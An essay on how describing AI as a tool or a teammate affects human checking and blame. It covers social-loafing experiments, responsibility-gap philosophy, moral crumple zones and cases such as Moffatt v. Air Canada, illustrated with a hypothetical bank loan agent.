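Social loafing means putting in less effort because other people share the task, and it may happen with machines too. *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes two studies of 400 people each on whether labeling AI a "teammate" instead of a "tool" encourages social loafing. In one, people screened investments for a venture capital fund. In the other, they moderated online content, and the researcher varied both the label and how accountable people were for their work.

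The title of the associated paper claims that describing AI in human terms "induces social loafing". The data description doesn't give the size of the effect, so it adds little to Wiles's figures. The content moderation study has the more useful design, because it can test whether accountability protects people from the label's effect. If it does, the bank could keep the name Robin and make clear to the officer that she must account for her decisions; otherwise the bank would have to drop the name.

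Older experiments gave people a robot partner instead of describing the same machine in two ways. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which people searched images for defects, either alone or in a team with a robot. Those working alone found about four out of five defects, and those with the robot found about three out of five. Both groups searched for about as long, and the people with the robot covered slightly less of the images, but that difference wasn't significant. The people with the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them.

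Participants in both groups strongly agreed that they had tried hard, done a good job and felt responsible for the task. This suggests that making the officer feel responsible may not be enough to solve the problem. She might sincerely feel responsible, spend her full four minutes on every file, and still miss the winter payslips. A bank also can't find out how well its staff check drafts by asking them.

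The study doesn't show that the word "teammate" caused people to miss defects, because the other group had no robot. The people who worked with the robot might have missed just as many defects if everyone had called it a scanner.

### What the bank hopes to gain from a name

The bank presumably had a reason for introducing Robin in the newsletter. Kropp told Rogelberg that managers put agents on organisation charts partly because they hope employees will accept the technology more readily. Employers may also care about how well a team holds together. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) say in *Working With AI* that this depends on whether people perceive the team's AI as a tool or a partner.

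In the ALEX-3 experiment, managers who read about an AI employee were no more eager to adopt AI than managers who read about a tool. Rogelberg adds that the AI employee group was 7% more worried about losing their jobs to AI and had 10% less trust in how their employers would use it. These figures are hard to reconcile with Krass's account, in which the groups as a whole didn't differ significantly. They may come from a pattern in the earlier survey rather than from the experiment. If so, companies that talk about AI employees may have more anxious staff for some other reason, such as recent layoffs.

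The worry is understandable. Krass reports that one manager told the researchers that putting AI on the org chart is a good way to make people feel easily replaceable. A loan officer who sees Robin listed next to her might conclude that she could be replaced.

*What's in a Name* (2026), a study in *Human Factors*, compares three roles for AI (teammate, support and tool) and examines whether they affect people's acceptance of AI by changing how much agency and conscious experience people attribute to it. According to the abstract, use of the word "teammate" has outpaced the evidence. Acceptance is also a poor measure of oversight. The officer who accepts Robin most warmly may be the one who signs everything, and a company that measures only acceptance could count this as a success.

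### Blame in stories

The managers in Wiles's study had work to check. Other researchers give people a short story about something that went wrong and ask who was responsible, which is cheaper and lets them make smaller changes to the wording.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told people about an AI system that gave dangerous medical advice. Some read a version that described the AI as acting, and others read one that described it as an instrument. In the bank example, the two versions would be "Robin refused the loan" and "the bank refused the loan using Robin". People with little experience of AI gave the system more responsibility when the wording made it an agent, but people with more experience didn't.

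This fits Bryson's fear that describing machines as making decisions will shift blame toward them, but only for part of the public. It contrasts with Wiles's result, in which the label affected managers at the companies that had gone furthest in giving AI a formal place. Both results could hold if people differ in what makes them take a description seriously. Someone who knows little about AI may believe what the sentence implies, while someone who knows more may ignore the sentence but notice that her employer has given the software a job title. This is speculation, and the two studies used very different tasks, but it would explain why neither found an effect on everyone.

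The word "tool" doesn't reliably keep responsibility with people, either. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked people about a driver whose car had a warning system, which ran on AI in some versions of the story but not in others. People considered both systems mere tools, yet they assigned some responsibility to the AI system but not to the ordinary one. So a person may sincerely say that the loan agent is only a tool and still think the refusal was partly its fault. Researchers who want to measure the effects of the tool view therefore have to ask people about blame directly, because they can't infer it from the word people use.

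*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, used stories about lending in which a human decision maker worked with either an AI system or another person. The pair rejected an applicant for discriminatory reasons, lent money irresponsibly, or made a fairly harmless filing error. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the decision maker's responsibility 10 points higher on average when the partner was an AI.

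If Wiles is right that people push responsibility onto an AI employee, it seems odd that a human with an AI partner ends up with more of it. But the experiments make different comparisons. Wiles kept the AI and changed its description. Nyilasy and colleagues changed the partner from a person to a machine. Suppose people would give the officer these scores for the same bad refusal:

| The officer's partner | Her responsibility out of 100 |
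|---|---|
| A human colleague | 50 |
| An AI that the bank calls an employee | 60 |
| An AI that the bank calls a tool | 65 |

These invented numbers agree with both results. The officer is more responsible with an AI partner than with a human colleague, who can take a large part of the blame. Calling the AI an employee reduces her share only a little.

Nyilasy and colleagues set all four experiments in lending, so the result is relevant to the bank but may not hold for other kinds of work. Their participants also judged fictional mistakes that had already been discovered, whereas the officer has to decide how carefully to read before she knows whether there is a mistake.

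### What the labels changed

| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles's managers, whole sample, according to Krass | Supposed author: AI tool, AI employee or human | No significant differences overall |
| Wiles's managers with AI agents on the chart, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy | Supposed author: AI tool or AI employee | With "AI employee", 16% fewer errors caught, 44% more requests for review, and more accountability for the AI |
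| Petersen and Almor | AI as agent or as instrument in a story | More responsibility for the agent, among people with little AI experience |
| Longin, Bahrami and Deroy | Warning system with or without AI | AI shared responsibility, though people considered both systems tools |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Human's partner: AI or another human | Human got 10 points more responsibility beside an AI |
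| Defect search, according to the British Psychological Society | Working alone or with a robot | About 3 of 5 defects found with the robot, and 4 of 5 alone |

Only Wiles's experiment and the one by Petersen and Almor report what happened when the description of AI was changed. In both, presenting AI as an agent or employee led only some people to shift responsibility toward it. This modestly supports defenders of the tool view, who argue that the word "tool" helps keep blame with humans.

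Wiles's experiment also counts against a simple version of the opposing claim, that seeing AI as a tool makes people careless and seeing it as a colleague would make them attentive. Wherever the label detectably changed how well managers checked the work, those who thought they were using a tool did better. A critic could fairly reply that nobody in the experiment was told that the AI was a *mere* tool, or that its methods didn't matter. The tool description may even have encouraged managers to think of the drafts as their own work, which is nearly the opposite of the indifference that critics worry about.

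The experiments provide much less evidence about understanding. Managers looked for errors in finished documents, but they did not have to predict what the AI would do with a new document or explain how it had made its mistakes. An officer might catch every wrong figure in a draft without knowing that the agent averages three months of income.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

All these studies measure perceived responsibility, meaning how responsible people think they or others are. A label can change this perception without changing anyone's actual responsibility, which depends on knowledge, control and role.

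Wiles's managers had the same documents, the same 20 minutes and the same chance to correct the errors, whatever they were told about the author. Those who assigned part of the accountability to ALEX-3 were still accountable for that part. Kropp tells Rogelberg in an interview that "there can't actually be accountability for an AI" because it can't lose its job or get a bad performance review. If a human Alex had written the drafts, a manager could reasonably have thought that he owed part of the explanation, but if she assigns that part to ALEX-3, nobody is left who owes it.

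The public can misplace blame in a similar way. O'Donnell mentions a bomb strike on a girls' school in Iran that many people blamed on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, although he thinks all the signs point to a series of human errors. If he is right, the people who made those errors were still responsible for the strike.

The tool label can cause the reverse mistake. Suppose the bank bans the name Robin and reminds the officer every morning that the agent is only a tool and the decisions are hers. She may come to feel fully responsible for refusing the roofer, even though she had four minutes and couldn't see which months the agent had averaged. That feeling would not count as a harm in any of these experiments. The managers in Wiles's experiment could find the errors by reading their documents, so it was reasonable to want them to feel responsible for doing so, but the officer may need information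 that the bank hasn't given her.

The roofer may misjudge her as well. The results of Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that outsiders would hold her more responsible for a bad refusal made with an AI than for one made with a human colleague, perhaps because they assume that a person who works with a machine is in charge. She would then get extra blame for a decision she influenced less than she probably would have in a conversation with a colleague.

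According to HCAMag, Wiles advises that a person should own every agent and answer for its mistakes. This would prevent confusion like that surrounding Kevin, and the company wouldn't have to choose between "tool" and "employee". Kropp likewise told Rogelberg that he isn't against naming AI systems or putting them on the chart, as long as employers watch for the change in behaviour and manage it.

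At the bank, the value of this advice depends on whom the directors make Robin's owner. The loan officer would know that she was responsible but would be no better able to find the missing months. The manager who controls the three-month rule and the daily quota could change how the bank handles the next roofer's application.

The bank could also test how much the name matters compared with the information officers see. It could give some officers drafts from "Robin" and others the same drafts from "the loan tool", and show half of each group a screen with twelve months of income for every applicant. It could then plant a few mistakes in the drafts and compare how many each group caught. If the screen helped a lot and the name hardly at all, the bank would know to spend its money on the screen and could use either name.

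## Can anyone be responsible for what a machine does if nobody could foresee it?

Suppose the bank appoints the manager who controls the three-month rule as Robin's owner, and he accepts. The florist then knows whom to ask about the refusal the agent drafted overnight, after treating her dead partner's half of the takings as income that had stopped. But the manager can truthfully tell her that nobody at the bank had thought about dead business partners, and that he could not have known what the agent would do about one. If this excuses him, it probably excuses everyone else too, and then nobody is morally responsible for the refusal.

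### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for what happens when a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. The operator has control because she can learn what the thing will do from the operating manual or, for a candle, from common knowledge.

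Bryson relies on much the same rule when she says that damage from a tool is the operator's fault unless poor manufacturing caused it. The tool view needs such a rule because it assumes that the person who used or made a tool is responsible for what it does. Matthias thinks the rule fails for learning machines because no manual can list what they will do.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about weapons that choose their own targets. The two versions combine into one argument, which applies to the florist as follows:

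1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts. This is why it seemed unfair to blame the officer for the roofer's refusal.
2. The people who make a learning machine can't predict or control what it does in each case. The engineers who trained the agent never wrote a rule about dead business partners.
3. The people who use the machine can't do so either. The officer was at home when the agent decided how to count the florist's income, and she had never seen a similar file.
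4. The machine can't be morally responsible for anything.
5. There are no other candidates. The bank's directors approved the purchase, but they know even less about the agent than the officer does.
6. So nobody is morally responsible for the refusal.

Sparrow rules out the machine because he holds that a responsible party must be a fitting target of punishment or reward. Punishment has to make its target suffer, in a way that would trouble us if we later learned the target was innocent. The bank could delete Robin, but if the officer turned out to have made the mistake, nobody would feel that the bank owed Robin an apology. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots.

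Matthias and Sparrow draw different lessons from the responsibility gap. Matthias thinks giving up learning machines isn't realistic, so moral practice and the law have to change. Sparrow thinks we owe an enemy, at the least, that someone can answer for killing him, and he concludes armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons.

If the argument works, defenders of the tool view can still say that only humans are responsible, but it no longer follows that some human is responsible for each harm. Calling the agent a tool was supposed to assure the roofer and the florist that someone would be.

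### What people could have foreseen

Matthias's examples are machines that keep learning while people use them. A lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting. A robot dog learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Such machines learn by trial and error, so no engineer could remove all their errors.

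The loan agent probably doesn't learn on the job in this way, so the bank could have run a few thousand invented applications through it before the first real one. If those had included some outdoor trades, the winter problem would have shown up within a day. The roofer's rejection was therefore foreseeable, so it is reasonable to ask who should have foreseen it. The florist's case is harder, because no set of tests can include every misfortune that applicants might describe to a bank.

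The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's claim as one of degree: the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This seems more plausible than the numbered version. The engineers had some influence over how the agent treats bereaved applicants, and the bank had more, because it chose to let the agent handle such cases alone.

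Sparrow puts more weight on autonomy than on learning. He thinks that the more a system chooses for itself, the less anyone else can be responsible for what it does. He compares military robots with child soldiers, who make real choices but can't fully understand them. When the children kill civilians, he writes, nobody is responsible. But most people would say that the commander who armed them is responsible, and that his inability to control them makes it worse. If they are right, people can be blamed for handing power to something they can't control, and their lack of control doesn't excuse them.

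### The decision to use it

One possible answer, which Sparrow considers, is that whoever decides to use the machine is responsible for what it does. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and he is responsible if they do. Sparrow allows that the comparison may hold for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he thinks it fails for weapons that really choose their targets, because the officer would be answering for choices he didn't control.

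Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less worried in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They think a car company's manager can be to blame for putting a vehicle on the road if he knew that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough, even if he didn't foresee the particular crash.

Matthias says that a statistical fact, such as that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, doesn't help to decide who is responsible because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But a garage that knows one in a thousand of its brake pads fails can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which car would crash. Similarly, a bank that knows roughly how many good applicants its agent refuses knows enough to be responsible for taking that risk.

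The bank may even have chosen which kind of mistake its system makes. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), points out that the designers of a credit system may care more about avoiding bad loans than about accuracy, and may accept that it will turn away some people who would have repaid. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer that was similarly designed to risk false alarms rather than miss a tumour. He thinks the programmer isn't responsible for the false alarms, because this was the right choice. But a person can be responsible for a choice without being to blame for it, and whoever made this one can be asked to defend it.

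Cases where the risk was reasonable are harder. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that nobody may be to blame in these cases. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took proper care. Simpson and Müller think a society has to reduce the total risk from a technology and keep the risk to each person as low as possible. Once it has done both, they don't consider the remaining gap in responsibility a moral problem.

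A bank could easily think that it had met this standard when it hadn't. Suppose that 1,000 people who would repay a loan apply for one, and that 50 of them do seasonal work:

| Applicants who would repay | Officers wrongly refuse | The agent wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 950 with regular income | 57 (6%) | 19 (2%) |
| 50 with seasonal income | 3 (6%) | 15 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 34 (3.4%) |

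The agent makes far fewer mistakes in total, but a roofer's chance of a wrong refusal is now five times as high as before. Directors who looked only at the bottom row would miss this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller make the tolerable level of failure sound like a technical question for engineers. Whether roofers should carry more risk so that salaried people can carry less is clearly not a technical question.

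So the decision to use the agent makes someone responsible more often than Matthias and Sparrow allow. But that person is responsible only for a risk, which leaves the florist's question about her loan unanswered.

### Machines with supervisors

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks there are usually responsible people much closer to the event. He accepts that automated cars and weapons are agents of a limited kind. But he thinks people are responsible for what these machines do, because people give them their goals and supervise them, and can stop them or change how they work. He thus shares the tool view's conclusion that people are responsible without describing the machines as tools, since a supervisor can be responsible for what a subordinate does.

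Whether this closes the gap depends on how much people actually supervise the machine. Matthias thinks supervision is impossible when a machine has information its operator lacks, or when it works too fast and handles too many variables, like a system that runs 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. He adds that people often buy such a machine because no expert is available to check its results. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who has no time to question the software that marks aircraft on his screen as friends or enemies. The pilot makes the final decision, but it's unclear how much of it is his. The loan officer, with 120 drafts a day, is in a similar position.

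Nyholm's reply works better for the officer's managers. They gave the agent its goal, and they can narrow its powers or switch it off. They could do this well without reading individual files if they reviewed its mistakes every month, broken down by trade. But they couldn't notice the florist's case this way, because it is the only one of its kind. If they had no reason to expect trouble with bereaved applicants, they can again be responsible for the risk at most.

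### Would a gap matter?

Other philosophers doubt that there is much of a problem. Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because responsibility takes several forms and people can still use some of them when blame is out of place. Peter Königs asks what would be so bad about a gap. Kiener thinks that something has gone wrong, but admits in *AI and Responsibility* that very few people who write about responsibility gaps explain why the gaps are serious.

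Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that the disagreement over responsibility gaps comes from how we think about responsibility rather than from any advanced technology. They trace it to an old question about metaphysical priority, meaning roughly which facts about responsibility depend on which others. Someone might think that control and knowledge settle who is responsible before anybody blames anyone, so that a gap is something we discover. Someone else might think that responsibility depends on our practices of holding each other to account, in which case we could close a gap by changing those practices.

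*Uncovering the gap* argues that the problem reduces to one of two others. It may be the familiar problem of many hands, in which so many people each contribute a little that nobody seems responsible for the result. This fits the roofer's case well, since one person set the income period, another bought the agent, and another fixed the quota. Otherwise, we have to accept that groups can be responsible. People do say that "the bank" treated someone badly, and they don't always mean that one of its employees did.

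Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have some answers for Königs. If nobody can be blamed, designers and operators have less reason to be careful, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and people may look for a scapegoat. These are real problems, but a society could reduce most of them without finding anyone to blame. It could fine companies for bad outcomes and pay victims from an insurance fund. Matthias notes that we already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

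Susienka's objection applies even when the machine is right, so no insurance fund can resolve it. She is mainly concerned with decisions by people who have special duties to the person affected, such as a judge sentencing a defendant. She thinks someone has to "bear the moral weight" of such a decision by endorsing it as their own, knowing what it will do to this particular person's life. Someone who only passes on a statistical model's output treats the defendant as a member of a category. Susienka also worries that people who hand over their decisions may lose the habit of taking responsibility for anything.

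Susienka doesn't think a human signature is enough, since the signer may be reluctant to overrule the system and will feel less responsible for the result. This describes the loan officer well enough, but refusing a loan is less serious than imposing a prison sentence. Banks also refused people by rule and form letter long before they had AI, and some applicants would rather have an accurate decision from a machine than a well-meant mistake from an officer. Susienka claims a right to a human decision in only some high-stakes cases, and she wants public debate to determine which ones. They might include a mortgage refusal that makes a family lose its home, but probably not a decision about the roofer's loan for a new van.

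### Answering without being at fault

Kiener turns the problem around and says that too many people are responsible. His starting point is an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be wrong to blame the driver. It would also be appalling if he called the death bad luck and said that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, and he calls this kind of responsibility strict moral answerability. A person has it if two things are true of her:

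- She caused the harm or contributed to it.
- She had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

She can be answerable without having been negligent or having foreseen anything. So the condition about control and knowledge, on which the whole argument for a responsibility gap depends, applies to blame but not to answerability.

In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car crashes in fog. Carol, an engineer, wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it mistakes a brief break in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan each have to answer for the whole crash, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people are involved.

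At the bank, the same test picks out the officer, her manager, the engineer, several people at the company that trained the model, and perhaps the directors. For Kiener, the real difficulty is that the florist can't demand answers from all of them, and choosing one would be arbitrary and unjust.

The difficulty looks smaller than Kiener suggests, because he also says that some people have stronger reasons to answer than others and that it may be right to approach them first. The florist wouldn't be acting arbitrarily if she began with the manager who let the agent settle unusual cases alone.

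His own solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. His earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, considers whether people can become responsible for harm that AI causes simply by saying that they are. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens make a similar proposal for military robots. Under what they call "blank check" responsibility, a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. This would meet Sparrow's complaint that it's unfair to blame an officer for something he couldn't control, since the officer would have agreed to take responsibility.

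Critics object that nobody can create responsibility where none exists. Kiener can now reply that if many people are already answerable, the volunteer creates no new responsibility and only gives the others permission to come to her first.

The value of volunteering to take responsibility depends on who does it. A director who accepted responsibility for everything the agent did would have a strong motive to find out what it was doing, and the power to change it. The loan officer has in effect accepted open-ended responsibility 120 times a day, but she did it to keep her job, and she can't change anything.

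Kiener's account also closes the gap partly by requiring less of an answer. He says that people can answer for something without being able to explain it in detail, and that "I did my best, but I failed" can be enough. This may be what matters most to grieving parents who know that the driver was careful. But the roofer would learn that the bank was sorry and still not know why it had refused him.

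### Four gaps

The replies succeed against different problems, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's division helps to separate them. They think that "the" responsibility gap is at least four connected gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved in the florist's refusal has a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons for a decision to the person affected | The officer can't tell the roofer why he got a refusal |
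| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A state-owned bank can't get its software supplier to say how the agent works |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and who are able and willing to do it | The engineer thinks that lending is the bank's business, and the bank thinks that the agent is the engineer's |

(Their "moral accountability" covers explaining a decision but not bearing its consequences.)

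Matthias, Sparrow and most of those who replied to them are mostly concerned with culpability. If the decision to use the agent was reckless, someone is culpable. If it was reasonable, Königs can ask why we need a culprit. But the roofer asked for a reason, not a culprit, and he could still be left without one even if the bank had named someone to blame, paid him compensation and apologised.

The four gaps also have different causes. A company that won't disclose how its system works can create a gap in public accountability even if the system is simple. A gap in active responsibility can arise without any AI, when two departments each assume the other is checking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distrust single remedies. They warn against "technical solutionism", the belief that better explanations from the software would be enough, and against the hope that new rules about who pays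 would be enough.

### Tracking and tracing

They favour designing for meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. They use a 2018 account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which applies to a whole arrangement of machines, people and rules. It has two conditions.

**Tracking** requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and the roofer's summer income is a reason to think that he will. Tracking fails if neither the agent nor anyone around it responds to that income. A person can respond instead of the machine, but tracking doesn't always require a person to be watching. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a self-driving car in a dedicated lane, with signs it can read and few surprises, could be under meaningful human control without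 a supervisor. By the same standard, an officer who signs every draft may contribute no control.

**Tracing** requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person who designs, develops or uses the system knows enough about what it can and can't do. The same person must also be aware that others may rightly hold her responsible for the system's behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role.

At the bank, several people meet part of this condition:

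| | Knows what the agent can and can't do | Knows that it's her or his job, and can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Partly: she has seen it go wrong on seasonal pay | Knows that she must answer, but can't rerun a file or take more time |
| Engineer | Partly: she knows where the three-month average comes from, but not what it does to roofers | Could change the setting, but doesn't regard refusals as her concern |
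| Manager | No: he sees how many files the agent closes | Has the authority to change the rule and the quota |

Tracing fails here because the condition requires one person to have both the knowledge and the capacity, and the three people involved each have only a part. This matches the roofer's experience of being passed from one to the next. The officer could fix this by spending twenty minutes telling the manager what the agent does to roofers. The manager would then have both the knowledge and the capacity for that kind of case, and he'd have no excuse if it happened again the following winter.

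### How much someone has to understand

Tracing connects the two claims against the tool view, because a loss of understanding would lead to a loss of responsibility. If treating AI as a mere tool leaves nobody at the bank knowing enough about the agent, then nobody there meets the condition for fair blame, and whoever the bank names is responsible in name only.

But tracing requires less understanding than this argument may suggest. Knowing what a system can and can't do is practical knowledge, the kind that Holtgrave's painter has of her robot. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable software isn't sufficient for closing the gaps, because an explanation may be available only afterwards, to a few experts with plenty of time. It isn't always necessary either, because a person can know that a system is opaque and take this into account. A manager who knows that the agent does strange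 things with bereaved applicants, and that nobody can say why, knows enough to be blamed for letting it handle them alone.

The opacity of neural networks therefore doesn't by itself create a gap in culpability, but it can create one in moral accountability, because someone who knows from practice how the agent tends to behave may still not know the reason for a particular refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain to a patient how she reached a diagnosis, because it came from a system that even its designers don't fully understand. She may still have been right to trust the system.

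If only people who understand the agent can be blamed for what it does, a director can best avoid blame by learning nothing about it. If he only asked once a month how many files it had closed, he could always say that he didn't understand it.

Few people would accept that excuse from him, because he could have asked other questions. We blame a landlord who never had the boiler checked, even if he didn't know it leaked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that managers who release unpredictable cars "could and should have known better". The attitude behind the word "mere" can do most harm here. A director who thinks a tool deserves no attention beyond its output will neglect his duty to find out, and he may sincerely believe he has no such duty. But his ignorance is then his own fault, so his responsibility is more than nominal.

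That answer works only for things he could have found out. Nobody could have told him in advance what the agent would do about a dead business partner, but he could have known that such cases would turn up and that he didn't know how the agent would handle them. That was reason enough to have the agent stop when an applicant reported a death and leave the file until morning, when the officer could have phoned the florist to ask whether the shop was still doing well.

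## Who is held to account when an AI system causes harm?

The law often makes people pay for harm they couldn't have foreseen. An employer usually has to compensate people harmed by an employee's careless mistake, and a manufacturer usually has to compensate people injured by its defective product, even if neither is to blame. So even if there is a responsibility gap, some victims may still be compensated. But institutions can also hold the wrong person to account. The loan officer's name is at the bottom of the roofer's letter, so anyone looking for someone to blame will probably start with her.

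### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish thinks that people sometimes take the blame for a system over which they had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the reputation of the technology, and often of the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

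Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but they were acting on wrong information from the control room. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble started, and kept the reactor running.

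Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane by hand. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

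Regulators, like journalists, can cause blame to fall on the human operator. American regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the takeover then goes wrong, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame. If the bank approved the loan agent on condition that an officer review every draft, each bad refusal would likewise count as a failed review.

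Not every operator takes the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated that it hadn't delivered the dose. Lawsuits followed against the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* attributed the error to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have seen the fault, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents. The machine had also plainly malfunctioned, whereas the loan agent averaged the roofer's last three months of income because somebody had set it up that way. The loan officer could also in principle have asked about the summer, so she is in much the same position as the reactor operators.

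Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often the pattern occurs, and she writes about public blame in America rather than legal liability. The lending experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues give her idea some support, since participants held a decision maker more responsible when she worked with an AI than when she worked with another person.

An operator can also deserve some of the blame. In 2018 a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking didn't work while Uber's software was in control. Police said that the safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation. Her conviction is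 hard to call a mistake, because she was supposed to watch the road. But the courts punished no one else, even though Uber had hired her to sit through hours of uneventful driving and then react within seconds.

### "It's how you use it"

People can also shift blame toward the operator by their choice of words. "AI is just a tool, and what matters is how you use it" sounds like a call for responsibility. People can use the same tool well or badly, and the slogan implies that the user therefore determines the outcome.

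Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, accepts that AI is a tool and that how people use it matters, but argues that other things matter too. Seat belts save lives however skilled the driver is, so what happens in a crash depends partly on people other than the driver. He also argues that tools are not neutral, because their design makes some behaviour easier than others. A chair encourages people to sit still and face forward. The loan agent's screen gives the officer a place to sign but no way to run a file again, so it encourages any officer to sign.

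Elavsky overstates his case when he writes that tools "use *us* by their design", since a tool such as a chair has no intentions. He is more convincing about the remedy the slogan suggests. If harm comes from bad use, the obvious answer is to teach people to use the tool properly, and the manufacturer doesn't have to change anything. The bank could send the officer on a course in responsible AI, but she would still have the same screen and the same four minutes.

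The slogan is roughly right about some harms. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot to help him write threatening letters to his neighbour is mainly to blame for the letters, because he knew what he was doing and could easily have stopped. The same can't be said of the officer, and calling AI a "tool" doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

A company can also escape blame by describing AI in the opposite way, as autonomous. Engineers call a system autonomous if it carries out operations without a prompt at each step, but moral philosophers since Kant have used the word for a rational being's capacity to govern itself by principles. Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn in *The accountability vacuum* that confusing these meanings makes "the agent did it autonomously" sound like a complete explanation. If an agent deletes a company's database, somebody decided what it was allowed to delete. They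 also call such failures "everyone's and no one's", which seems too pessimistic by their own account, since whoever set the permissions can be asked to explain that decision.

### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known legal case about blaming the machine involves less than a thousand dollars. In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, but a page linked in the reply ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the refund within a week but didn't get it, although an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

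In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, inferred that the airline was "in effect" treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". People often report his inference as something Air Canada said. Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have excused it if a human at the ticket desk had given the same wrong answer.

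Rivers decided that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of the website against another. He ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

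Rivers treated the chatbot as the airline's equipment, as the tool view would, but the airline's liability didn't depend on whether the chatbot was more like a web page or a clerk. Companies generally have to answer for what their employees tell customers too, so Moffatt would probably have won after talking to a person.

Business Law Today notes that this wasn't a court decision and that courts don't have to follow it. It was also an unusually easy case, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the wrong answer and Rivers could work out the loss by comparing fares. The roofer has a courteous letter that gives a plausible reason. Nobody owed him a loan, so even if he found out about the three winter months, he would struggle to prove that the mistake cost him a particular sum.

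### A driver and a carmaker

The user had done nothing wrong in Moffatt's case. Blame is harder to assign in car crashes, because the driver and the manufacturer may both be at fault. Elish quotes Elon Musk saying in 2015 that Tesla's Autosteer was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off". Musk added that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and couldn't abdicate responsibility. A driver who heard both statements might reasonably have wondered how attentive he had to be.

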